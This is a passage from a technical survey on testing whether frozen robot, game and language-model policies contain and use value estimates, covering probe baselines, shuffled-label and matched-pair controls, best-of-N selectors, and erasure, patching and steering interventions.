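An upper bound on the readout's accuracy is also useful. Belinkov describes studies that train a separate, unrestricted model to predict the property directly from the input. If such a model explains 60% of the variance in value and the readout explains 55%, the features have kept nearly all the information about value in the observation.

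A probe on an untrained network can be almost as accurate as one on a trained network. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, and a linear probe on the result reached 96.3%, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. A near tie in accuracy is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove that training added nothing to the features.

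For robots, Zhang and colleagues found that a readout on a random projection explained 56% of the variance on new demonstrations of familiar tasks. Pi0.5's best readout explained 74%, so only 18 of those 74 percentage points needed learned features of any kind.

For language models, the natural baseline is a classifier that uses only the text, not the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probes for the kind of thinking a question demands, on a six-level scale. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts was right 73% of the time. A probe that scored 75% would therefore be far above chance but barely better than the word-count classifier.

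Probes sometimes beat text baselines by a wider margin. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a request requires, using 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79% on the dimension the wording was meant to disguise, against about 62% for the stronger text classifiers. A similar test for value would use scenes that look close to success but are not, such as a gripper that has reached the shelf after dropping the bottle.

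### Clocks and task names

In a successful episode, the value label rises at every step, so elapsed time predicts it well. Task identity also helps predict it, because the robot succeeds more often at some tasks than others. Zhang and colleagues tested both as baselines. The fraction of the episode elapsed explained 3% of the variance, and task identity explained none.

A linear fit to one cue at a time is a weak baseline, because a readout on rich features could combine the step number with the task name. Step 100 is near the end of a task that takes 110 steps, but not of one that takes 250. Zhang and colleagues added a stricter test. They paired frames from the same task and step whose labels differed by at least 0.2, and counted how often the readout scored the better frame higher. It did so in 94.2% of 4,605 pairs, and ten versions of the readout averaged 92.2%. The step and task name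 were the same within each pair, so they could not have produced that ordering, but anything visible in the scene could have, including how far the plate had already moved.

The same test included a shuffled control, which scored 50.05%. This result adds little evidence because the control randomly swapped which frame in each pair counted as better, and even a perfect readout would score about 50% under that rule.

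Refitting the probe on shuffled labels is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and fits a new probe to them. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.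 A value readout could be tested the same way, by shuffling labels among frames from the same step of the same task.

How one splits the data matters as much. On another benchmark, RobotWin, Zhang and colleagues fitted a readout to Pi0.5's vision features that explained 87% of the variance on new demonstrations of tasks in its training data. On unfamiliar tasks its R² was −0.85, much worse than always predicting the average, so what it had learned was specific to the training tasks.

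### Slow drift can look like value

Nearby frames in an episode are similar, and so are their labels. The clearest example of the problems this can cause comes from neuroscience.

In a common experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of reward change from time to time. Researchers use its choices and rewards to estimate the value it would place on each option if it learned by Q-learning. They count a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity correlates significantly with exactly one of the two estimated values. Studies of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, reported that 10 to 40% of neurons qualified.

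Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, ran this analysis on activity that could not have represented the values in question. They paired each neuron with values from a simulated experiment that had nothing to do with it:

| Source of the activity | Share classed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons whose firing rate drifts at random | 42% |
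| Motor cortex of a monkey in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, paired with unrelated values | 43% |
| Expected by chance | Just under 10% |

Simulated neurons that really did encode a value also came out at 42%, so the method could not tell them from random drift.

The cause is that both quantities change slowly. Estimated values move gradually as the animal learns, and firing rates drift as it gets tired or full. Each curve has only a few rises and falls in a session, so two unrelated curves will often line up by accident. The significance test treats every trial as a fresh piece of evidence and so underestimates how large an accidental correlation can be. If both series carry over a fraction ρ of their deviation from the average at each step, a standard approximation for the number of independent observations is

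$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues' robot data average 223 frames per attempt. Those frames are equivalent to about 23 independent frames if ρ = 0.9, and about two if ρ = 0.99.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that doubling the number of blocks in a session did not reduce the share of false positives. They instead compared a neuron's correlation with the values from its own session against its correlations with values from other sessions, which it could not have been tracking. In one set of basal ganglia recordings, this cut the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

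Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalyzing recordings from rats and monkeys. They agreed that the conventional test gives too many false positives, and used four stricter tests that flagged only about 5% of simulated neurons with no value signal. With three of these, they still found action-value signals in every rat brain area they tested except one part of the striatum. The fourth, which compares across sessions, found fewer signals, but several areas were still above chance. Shin and colleagues suspect that this test is too strict, because sessions with similar reward schedules produce similar value curves, and a neuron that tracks one will correlate with the others.

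For a value readout, holding out whole episodes rules out accidental alignment, since an accident in the training episodes won't recur in new ones. It doesn't rule out drift that has the same cause every time, such as an arm that moves steadily from left to right during every attempt, so comparisons at the same step are also needed. The objection from Shin and colleagues also applies to swapping labels between two successful attempts at one task, which is a very weak control because their value curves are nearly the same. Margins of error should be based on the number of episodes, because the 311,719 frames contain only 1,400 outcomes.

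### Value or the choice itself

The standard analysis can also find action-value neurons in a learner that never computes a value, a problem that matters even more for policies. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that directly adjusts its probability of choosing each option, along with neurons whose firing followed that probability. The analysis classed 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing an option rises with its value and falls with the value of the alternative, so such a neuron correlates with both. Because of noise, often only one correlation reaches significance, and the analysis then treats the neuron as if it tracked that value alone.

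Every policy's features contain information about the action the policy is about to take. If the policy usually picks good actions, a readout can predict Q well by detecting that action and giving it a high score, even if the network never evaluates any actions.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest looking at the sum of the two values. In their models the choice depends on the difference, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_1+Q_2,\;Q_1-Q_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Q_1)-\mathrm{Var}(Q_2),$$

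so if both values vary equally, the sum is uncorrelated with the difference. In their simulations 47% of true action-value neurons correlated with the sum, compared with 6% of the neurons that followed choice probability, where chance was 5%.

This is a good test of the evaluation claim, but it gives little support to the control claim, because the part of value that a probe can most cleanly separate from the choice is the part common to all actions, which could not have determined which action the policy chose.

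### States that the policy never reaches

A good policy rarely fails, so its recorded data contains few failures with which to test what the features contain. If 90% of the recorded states lead to success, a head that always predicts success is right 90% of the time.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, handles this problem in a setting where the truth is known exactly. An agent emits symbols that move a hidden machine from state to state, shares control with a random process, and earns a reward if the machine ends in an accepting state. Allchin probes the agent's network for the current state and reports

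$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}},$$

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. With a majority of 90%, a probe that is right 95% of the time has recovered only half of what was left to find.

Allchin also fits a probe to states produced by random play, because an ordinary probe's accuracy depends both on how well the network tracks the state and on how narrow a range of states the agent keeps the machine in. A network of the same type trained directly to report the state did so perfectly, so the probe's poor recovery of the state in some agents reflected what they had learned rather than a limit of their networks. On a task that involves counting in threes, agents trained with PPO earned 96% of the best achievable reward, and the probe beat always guessing the most common state by 34 points. Agents trained with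 a weaker method earned about as much as random play, and the probe beat that baseline by 2 points. High reward without a decodable state was rare but did occur across the wider set of tasks.

Random actions can bring the robot into unusual states, but the policy must then take over and finish the episode if the outcome is to serve as a label for the policy's value. If the random actions continue, the outcome measures the value of acting randomly.

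### An early decision that was mostly in the text

These problems persist in better models. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model, Qwen3-8B, that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They wanted to know whether the model had already decided before it began to reason in writing. Their probe is for a decision rather than for value, but it faces the same problems.

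A linear probe predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC of 0.664 before any reasoning and 0.976 when the reasoning ended. The early score does not show that the policy had already decided, because a classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, and the difference was within the margins of error.

Accuracy would have been useless here. Speaking was correct at only about 13% of the points, so a model that never spoke would have scored about 87%. A probe could also have succeeded by telling two data sources apart, because the moments that called for speaking came from constructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from background dialogue. Mendi and Bent dealt with this by testing within one type of scenario at a time. A robot dataset has the same problem if its failures come from an older version of the policy or a different camera than its successes.

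The researchers chose the best layer using only training data, since picking the layer with the highest test score would have overstated the probe's accuracy. They also refitted probes on shuffled labels. In a related test with five categories, where guessing should give 20%, probes fitted to shuffled labels scored about 29%, so the theoretical chance level was too low a baseline.

Some early signals remained after the controls. In a version of the model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the same point, against 0.621 for the text. The reasoning model also showed a modest early signal beyond the text in full conversations. By the time the probe reached its late score of 0.976, the model had written out its reasoning, so the probe may have been detecting a conclusion already stated there. A classifier that also read the reasoning would be a stronger baseline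 than one that saw only the conversation.

### A checklist

The controls are easiest to apply in this order, because a mistake in the data will spoil every comparison that follows.

1. Define the label, including which policy acts after the state in question.
2. Record failures and unusual states as well as successes, all with the same equipment and the same version of the policy.
3. Hold out whole episodes and, separately, whole tasks. Base margins of error on the number of episodes.
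4. Choose the layer and the penalty on large weights using training data only.
5. Start with a linear head, and check how well it learns random labels attached to steps or tasks.
6. Report the baselines in the table above, and an upper bound from a model trained directly on the observations.
7. Compare frames from the same step of the same task, and refit the head on labels shuffled within those groups.
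8. Fit another head to the policy's action probabilities alone. If it predicts value equally well, the readout may only be detecting the choice.
9. Change the instruction while keeping the scene fixed, and check that the readout follows the new goal.

Passing the first seven tests is strong evidence for the content claim, and passing the last two adds evidence for the evaluation claim. The control claim remains open even if a readout passes all nine. For example, the delivery robot's network might learn to predict from camera images whether the battery will last to the chosen address. A readout of that feature could pass every test even if the robot didn't use the feature to decide whether to turn left or right.

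## Value readouts fitted to frozen robot and game policies

Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear readout to several robot policies besides Pi0.5 and to networks that had never controlled a robot. They then used one of the readouts to choose a robot's actions.

### Similar scores from networks that never acted

All the readouts used the same recordings, from a simulated set of tabletop tasks called LIBERO-Goal, and the same labels, which climb to 1 over a successful attempt and stay at 0 in a failed one. The table shows how much of the variance in these labels each readout explained on held-out data (R²):

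| Source of the features | Trained to control a robot | R², familiar tasks | R², unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA | Yes | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | No | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Readings of the robot's own position | No | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Pi0 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.07 |

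On unfamiliar tasks, the best policies beat the general-purpose image models by only 0.04. Even this may overstate their advantage, because each score comes from the best-scoring feature in its family. Pi0.5 and OpenVLA each have several layers among the candidates, while CLIP and DINOv2 each have one set of features.

The most likely explanation for such close scores is that all these networks' features capture the scene well, including where the plate is and whether the gripper holds the bottle, and the head learns which scenes tend to come before success. The 0.55 doesn't by itself show that Pi0.5 makes its own evaluation, because a head on CLIP's features scores 0.51 even though CLIP cannot attempt the task.

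Value depends on which policy is acting, but every row of the table uses labels from the same recorded attempts. For most of these policies, the labels therefore reflect another agent's results. If OpenVLA would have dropped a bottle that the recorded robot carried safely, a readout on OpenVLA's features would still learn to predict success.

Pi0.5's highest scores came from features in its vision encoder, which processes the camera image before the network combines it with the instruction. Zhang and colleagues swapped the instruction while keeping the image fixed, and the readout on these features never changed in 14,080 comparisons, because the features don't depend on the instruction. The readout therefore cannot evaluate progress towards the instructed goal. It probably does well on the recordings because the goal can be guessed from the image. For example, an arm carrying a bottle towards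 the wine rack is probably doing the wine-rack task.

Later layers do receive the instruction, and swapping it changed the readout's output there, but not in a consistent direction. If the readout measured progress towards the instructed goal, its output should usually fall when the instruction no longer matches what the arm is doing. With one readout, the original instruction scored higher than the swapped one in 54% of comparisons overall, but in 91% on the wine-rack task and only 9% on a task that involved opening the top drawer. On the drawer task, the original instruction scored 1.4 lower on average. The labels only run from 0 to 1, so some outputs must have been outside that range. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that language affects the features and that the readout is not a calibrated measure of reward.

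Their best offline evidence is still the matched-pair test, in which readouts correctly ordered about 92% of pairs from the same step of the same task. Such a pair can be two successful attempts, one with 10 steps left (a label of 0.90) and the other with 40 (0.67), and a camera image might well show that difference. All ten readouts in this test used Pi0.5's features, so we don't know whether CLIP would have done as well.

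Pi0, an earlier policy in the same family as Pi0.5, is the exception in the table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its features specialise in producing actions and have lost information about outcomes. If Pi0 performs these tasks well, its low score would suggest that a policy can act well without holding value in an easily readable form. However, Pi0's best score on unfamiliar tasks was far below that of a random projection, and it came from the vision encoder, which does not produce actions. A mistake in extracting or scaling the features could also explain the low score.

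The same question about what a readout measures applies to detectors of robot failure. *SAFE* (2025) reported that a VLA's features move into the same region when the policy is failing, even across tasks with different objects and instructions. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) predicted whether OpenVLA would fail from its layer-0 activations, averaged over the image. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.80, although most of the policy's computation comes after this layer. This suggests that the signal reflects the scene rather than the policy's evaluation of it. Identifying the task would also have helped the prediction, because OpenVLA's success rate was 80% on one task and 12% on another.

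Rogers and colleagues also restarted the policy from saved states to estimate when each failure became practically unavoidable. Before that point, the AUROC from the same activations was 0.65, so part of the higher score came from frames where the robot had little chance of recovering.

### Letting the readout choose

The selector mentioned earlier provides a second kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues used it to choose among 16 action chunks (short sequences of movements) sampled from Pi0.5. The readout scored the simulated scene after the first five actions of each chunk. If any chunks completed the task within those five actions, the selector chose the one of those with the highest readout score. Otherwise, it put the readout score and the simulator's reward on a common scale, added them, and chose the chunk with the highest total.

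They compared this selector with a random choice among the 16 candidates and with greedy decoding, in which the robot carries out the policy's standard output:

| Task | Episodes per method | Greedy | Random choice | Selector with readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the bottle on the wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

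The gains over random choice on the first two tasks are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 and p = 0.026). The drawer task showed no clear gain, although an earlier run of 50 episodes had shown a 16-point gain. Offline accuracy did not predict this difference, since the readout ordered 92% of the matched pairs correctly on the drawer task and about 95% on the other two. The selector was also slow, averaging 482 seconds per plate episode, compared with 22 for greedy decoding.

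The gains are evidence that the selector's score helps predict which actions will succeed, because an uninformative score would have done no better than random choice. We can't tell how much of this information came from the readout, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a selector that used only the simulator's reward and success signals. If the simulator gives no reward until the task is complete, the readout determined nearly all the choices and accounts for most of the gains.

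Such a gain is evidence against the readout having found what drives the policy. If Pi0.5 already chose the candidate with the highest score, selecting by that score would change nothing. The more a selector improves on a policy, the less likely it is that the policy was already fully using the same information. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion, describing a signal that the policy "does not fully exploit".

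How far the results support this conclusion depends on whether the selector is compared with random sampling or with the greedy policy. Suppose a policy correctly estimates that two actions have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and its log-probabilities are these values divided by 0.2, plus a constant. It samples the better action 73% of the time and succeeds about 55% of the time. A selector choosing from 16 samples will almost always find the better action and succeed about 60% of the time. That is about 5 points better than random sampling, even though the policy's values fully determine its probabilities, but no better than the greedy policy, which always takes the better action.

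The gain over greedy decoding is therefore more relevant, but the methods also differed in how often they replanned. The greedy robot carried out a whole chunk of actions before choosing again, while the selector and random choice chose again after five actions. On the plate task, random choice, which evaluates nothing, beat greedy decoding by 7 points. So some of the selector's 17.7-point advantage over greedy decoding may come from replanning more often. Testing a greedy robot that replans every five actions would show how much.

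The simulator also let the readout score scenes five actions in the future, which Pi0.5 cannot see when it chooses an action. The policy may have been unable to predict those scenes, in which case it hadn't failed to use an evaluation it had already computed.

### Selectors with and without the policy's features

In *V-VLAPS*, Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison using Octo, another VLA. They froze Octo and trained a small network on its features to predict the discounted outcome. They then used the predictions to guide a tree search, which tries out sequences of candidate chunks in a simulator. The control was the same search without the value predictions.

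With ten minutes of search per episode, the success rate was 87.4% with or without the value head, about 27 points higher than with Octo alone. The value head therefore added nothing overall. With 30 minutes, the success rate was 91.6% with the value head and 88.4% without it. Each figure comes from 500 episodes, so if the runs are independent, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

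Ren and colleagues found that many failed searches ran out of time near the starting state. There, every candidate was still far from completing the task, and the predicted values were too similar to help choose among them.

A selector can also work without access to the policy's features. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small vision-language model to estimate Q, using labels from tree searches that explored a frozen policy's candidate actions in simulation. During deployment, the Q-model scores the policy's candidate actions without a simulator. It raised Pi0.5's average success on 12 simulated tasks from 62.7% to 67.8%, and success on five real-robot tasks from 42.8% to 55.6%.

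Xie and colleagues also tested language models that plan sequences of skills. One Q-model, trained on searches with a Qwen3.5 model, raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 43.9% to 55.8% on one benchmark. The Q-model had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so its scores could not have been a readout of GPT-4o's own evaluation. Such a gain is evidence that the scores are useful and that the candidates differ, but not that the scores came from the policy. Linking a gain to the policy's features would require showing that a readout on them selects better candidates than an equally simple readout on other features, such as CLIP's.

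### Better actions or better luck

Xie and colleagues argue that frozen robot policies already produce good actions but cannot recognise them. In their tests, a single attempt succeeded 33% of the time, while at least one of 32 attempts succeeded 92% of the time. But repeated attempts can produce a high figure by luck alone. If every attempt has the same 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

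$$1 - 0.93^{32} \approx 0.90.$$

If the attempts have nothing in advance to tell them apart, no evaluator can pick the lucky one.

In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such a gain is luck. They studied world action models, which are robot policies that also predict how the scene will look after an action. They sampled 16 candidate chunks from one such model, Cosmos Policy, ran each from the same saved simulator state, and let the policy finish the episode. Picking the candidate with the best outcome appeared to raise the success rate from 46.1% to 58.3%.

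They then reran every candidate with new random seeds for everything that followed it. A selector given three outcomes for each candidate achieved only 9% of the apparent gain on a fresh run. Three outcomes are a noisy guide, so they ran 17 continuations per candidate on a second benchmark. There they estimated that a selector could achieve between 24% and 52% of the apparent gain for Cosmos Policy. The candidates differed little. After 16 steps in the first benchmark, the robot's hand was typically within a few millimetres of the same place.

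This weakens the inference that, because one of the samples succeeded, the policy had a better action available and failed to recognise it. It doesn't cast doubt on the success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, because the researchers counted how episodes ended after the selector had made its choices.

In games, the selector can even keep the luck. Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, studied frozen agents in Craftax, a survival game with random events. At certain points, they copied the game, let the policy play seven continuations of 20 steps, and resumed from the end of the one they selected. With a strong policy, the average returns were:

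| How the continuation was selected | Average return |
|---|---|
| No branching | 32.09 |
| At random | 32.00 |
| Highest reward collected in the 20 steps | 35.40 |
| That reward plus the agent's value head's estimate of the final state | 36.21 |

A rule with no value estimate achieved about 80% of the value head's gain. Most of this gain came from the selector keeping lucky outcomes of a choice the policy had already made, rather than from better actions. In 84.9% of decisions, all seven continuations began with the same action. When Admoni and colleagues gave all the continuations the same random events, the return fell to 31.53, slightly below the return with no branching.

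The proportions depend on how strongly the policy favors one action. With a weaker policy, all seven continuations began with the same action in only 15.1% of decisions, and differences between first actions accounted for 40.5% of the variation in returns. A selection experiment should therefore report both how often the selector changed the action and how much the score improved.

### Accurate about states, uninformative about actions

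Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos Policy's own value head on 1,200 episodes of the policy's behaviour. The fine-tuned head predicted eventual success from a state with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but its ranking of the policy's candidate actions within a single decision was almost unrelated to their outcomes. The rank correlation stayed between -0.05 and 0.05, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship.

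Some of this failure is unsurprising because the candidates were nearly identical. Gao and colleagues also shifted the policy's chosen movement by about 2 to 10 centimetres in different directions, which produced differences in success. The value head's rank correlation still averaged only 0.01 over eleven conditions in a simulated kitchen. A linear probe on the model's internal representation of the predicted future averaged 0.19 and reached 0.37 on one task that involved turning on a stove. The model therefore contained information that could help rank actions but was not reflected in the value head's output.

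The team traced part of the loss to the last step of the computation. Across a set of conditions from two benchmarks, a probe on the activations at the value head's position had a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the head's final output.

A value head can be accurate about states but not about actions because most of the variance in outcomes lies between states. Suppose the chance of success has a standard deviation of 0.3 across states and 0.03 across the actions available in one state. The actions then account for

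$$\frac{0.03^2}{0.3^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 1\%$$

of the variance. A head that ignored the action completely could still reach an R² of 0.99.

A readout with an R² of 0.55 for Pi0.5 could therefore rank the policy's candidate actions well or not at all. The matched-pair test doesn't settle this, because it compares frames from different attempts. Settling it would require comparing actions that were available to the policy in the same state.

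Gao and colleagues fitted two new readouts to correct a policy's movements. One predicts whether the policy's own movement will fail, and the other chooses among shifted versions of that movement only when the first predicts failure. Together they raised success from 76.9% to 81.6% on new episodes of familiar tasks, and a version trained without the test tasks raised it from 62.6% to 69.8% on unfamiliar ones. But on familiar tasks, a ranker that used only the current state and the direction of the shift did nearly as well as one that used the predicted future, gaining an estimated 1.9 points per decision compared with 2.5. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning which corrections work in which situations, not from an evaluation the policy had already made.

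### A language model's activations as a critic

Choi and colleagues use a linear readout in place of a critic when training a language model on problems with checkable answers. The readout uses activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the written reasoning, along with the entropy of the model's word choices, which measures how uncertain they were. They fit it to the average reward of *other* responses to the same prompt, so it estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, not whether one particular response is right.

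Training then uses the advantage R(x, y) − b, where R is the reward for response y to prompt x and b is the readout's estimate. Subtracting b reduces the noise in the updates. As long as b does not depend on y, it leaves their average direction unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

A readout that uses the reasoning in y breaks this condition. If it could detect perfectly whether y was correct, it would predict the reward exactly, every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing. Choi and colleagues avoid this by sampling two responses to each prompt and using the activations from each to estimate b for the other. In a test on mathematics, the trained model averaged 50.1% with this method and 40.7% without it. PPO with a separate critic as large as the policy reached 49.3%.

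Across 17 benchmarks, the method averaged 58.1% with one model and 49.9% with another, compared with 56.8% and 48.0% for DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO. The readout's accuracy held steady as the policy changed during training. A linear model on existing activations often predicted success as well as or better than a separate critic the size of the policy, which is good evidence for the content claim.

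It is much weaker evidence that the language model estimates its own chance of success. The equation above holds for any estimate that doesn't depend on the response, wherever it comes from, so better training shows only that the estimate is accurate enough to reduce noise. The separate critics could also predict success, so much of the information is available without the policy's activations. A model that is uncertain about its words is also probably wrong more often, so the entropy can predict success even if nothing in the network represents the chance of success.

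The experiment also could not show that this value determines which response the model gives. The readout estimates one number for each prompt, and every possible response shares it. The number might lead a model to reason for longer, but it gives no basis for choosing one answer over another. Choi and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the number when answering.

### Looking for value without labels in Pong

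A readout learns the standard of value in its labels, so one way to look for the agent's own standard is to use no labels. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried this with agents trained by PPO to play Pong, in an exploratory project they described on the forum LessWrong. They mainly studied an agent whose policy (the actor) and critic were separate networks, so the critic's training could not have put information about value into the actor's features. They expected the actor to need some internal representation of value to choose its moves.

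Their method adapts contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies a logical constraint. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a state worth v to one player should be worth −v to the other. The researchers recorded each moment of play from both sides and trained a probe to give opposite outputs for the two views. A second term in the training objective discouraged the probe from giving 0 for both.

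The probe found a direction that resembled value in the critic's last layer. In the actor, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both ball properties satisfy the constraint as well as value does, because they also reverse when the players swap places. The constraint cannot distinguish value from any other property that reverses this way, so the probe is likely to find whichever is most prominent. That is likely to be value in the critic's last layer, just before the network outputs it, and the ball's position and direction in the actor, which needs them to move the paddle.

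The researchers tried to remove the two ball features by normalising the activations, but did not test this step thoroughly. They also fitted supervised probes, using the critic's output as the label, and reported that these found value in both networks. The result for the actor is weak evidence that it evaluates states. The critic gave nearly even values until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could match much of its output by detecting that the ball had got past. The researchers also judged the probes by watching them during play, and did not measure how well they matched the critic or the actual returns.

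A commenter on the post proposed creating artificial states in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing amounts. The probe's output should change with the paddle's position if it tracks expected reward, but not if it tracks only the ball's side or direction.

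## Testing use by changing the features

Researchers test the control claim by changing the value content of a policy's features and checking whether its actions change. They run the policy up to a chosen layer, replace the features h with an edited version h′, run the remaining layers, and compare the new action with the original. The four interventions below differ in how they compute h′.

### Erasure

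Erasure removes whatever allows a probe to predict a property. For a linear probe with weight vector w, the simplest version removes the component of the features along w:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the property along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a probe, projected out its directions, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. They used this method to test which grammatical properties BERT, an early language model, relies on to predict words. Before any edit, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time.

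| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | BERT's accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |

A probe could predict where phrases start, but erasing this information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage erasure caused, although six is a small sample.

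The random directions are an essential control. Erasing grammatical relations took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and almost any edit of that size would ruin the model. *LEACE* (2023) presents a gentler method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. It removes everything that a linear probe could use while changing the features as little as possible on average. For a numerical property such as value, this means that no feature may have any covariance with it. If c lists each feature's covariance with value, μ is the average of the features and w is the least-squares readout, the LEACE formula reduces to

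$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h-\mu)}{w \cdot c}\; c.$$

The numerator is the predicted value minus the average. The edit moves the features along c until the predicted value equals the average.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than targeted erasure for two of the three properties, so the damage from targeted erasure was not evidence that BERT used those two. With LEACE, erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy from 94% to 87%, while accuracy in the random control stayed at 94%. BERT seems to use this information, but most of the 87-point drop in the original experiment probably came from damage to other information.

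If erasing value changes a policy's actions more than random erasure does, the later layers depend on something that the edit removed. To check whether this was the property itself, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model, retrained its last step and looked at whether accuracy recovered. Even with this check, erasure gives us no way to predict which way an action should change, so it cannot fully meet the definition of use. If the actions stay the same, the later layers don't need value to be linearly readable at that layer. They may still have it in another form, or an earlier layer may already have used it.

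### Patching

Activation patching replaces some of the policy's features with features from a run on another input. Suppose the left path is better in observation A and the right path is better in observation B. We run the policy on A and store its features, then run it on B with some of A's features copied in, and see whether it now goes left.

Copying every feature at a layer that all information passes through would just make the policy act as it did on A. Researchers therefore copy one component of the network, or one direction v of length 1:

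$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

If the action changes, the difference between A and B along v is enough to change it. This supports the control claim only if A and B differ along v only in value. That is hard to arrange because scenes with different best actions usually look different too. If the action does not change, the policy may not use the edited content, or unedited copies elsewhere may outweigh the edited one.

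### Steering along the readout direction

Steering adds a multiple of the readout's weight vector to the features. To move the predicted value from its current level y to a target y*, the edit is

$$h' = h + \frac{y^* - y}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If changing the features along w shifts the action in the predicted direction, and by more than a random vector of the same length does, then w can influence the action. Value may still not be responsible, because w may also change a correlated feature, as it did in the two-feature network.

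A null result from steering is hard to interpret because the push may have been too weak or at the wrong layer. It is more convincing if the same code succeeds on something known to be steerable. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 steering set-ups meaningfully improved the model's answers, although the same code did steer its refusals.

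Erasing this direction with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures changed accuracy by an average of +0.3. This conflicts with the steering results, which alone would suggest that the model ignores the direction. Liu attributes the conflict to entanglement, since about 88% of the direction overlaps with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers. On this account, erasure damaged information that the model needs to answer, but adding more of the direction did not supply the missing reasoning. Steering and erasure can therefore give different results for the same direction without either result being wrong.

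### Task progress in Pi0.5

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a readout of a value-like property, the fraction of a demonstration remaining, in a version of Pi0.5 fine-tuned on ten simulated tabletop tasks. They tested it at three levels, from least to most demanding: weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability. Weak decodability requires only that a probe predict the property on new data of the same kind. For steerability, editing the features to match another situation must make the policy act as it would in that situation.

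At the first level, a linear probe on layer 0 of the policy's language model explained 95% of the variance in progress. Probes on three robot-trained models did substantially better than probes on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which Pi0.5 was built, so robot training made progress easier to read. The comparison with raw observations is less informative, because the probe on raw observations was off by about 12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the probe broke down rather than that the images lacked the information.

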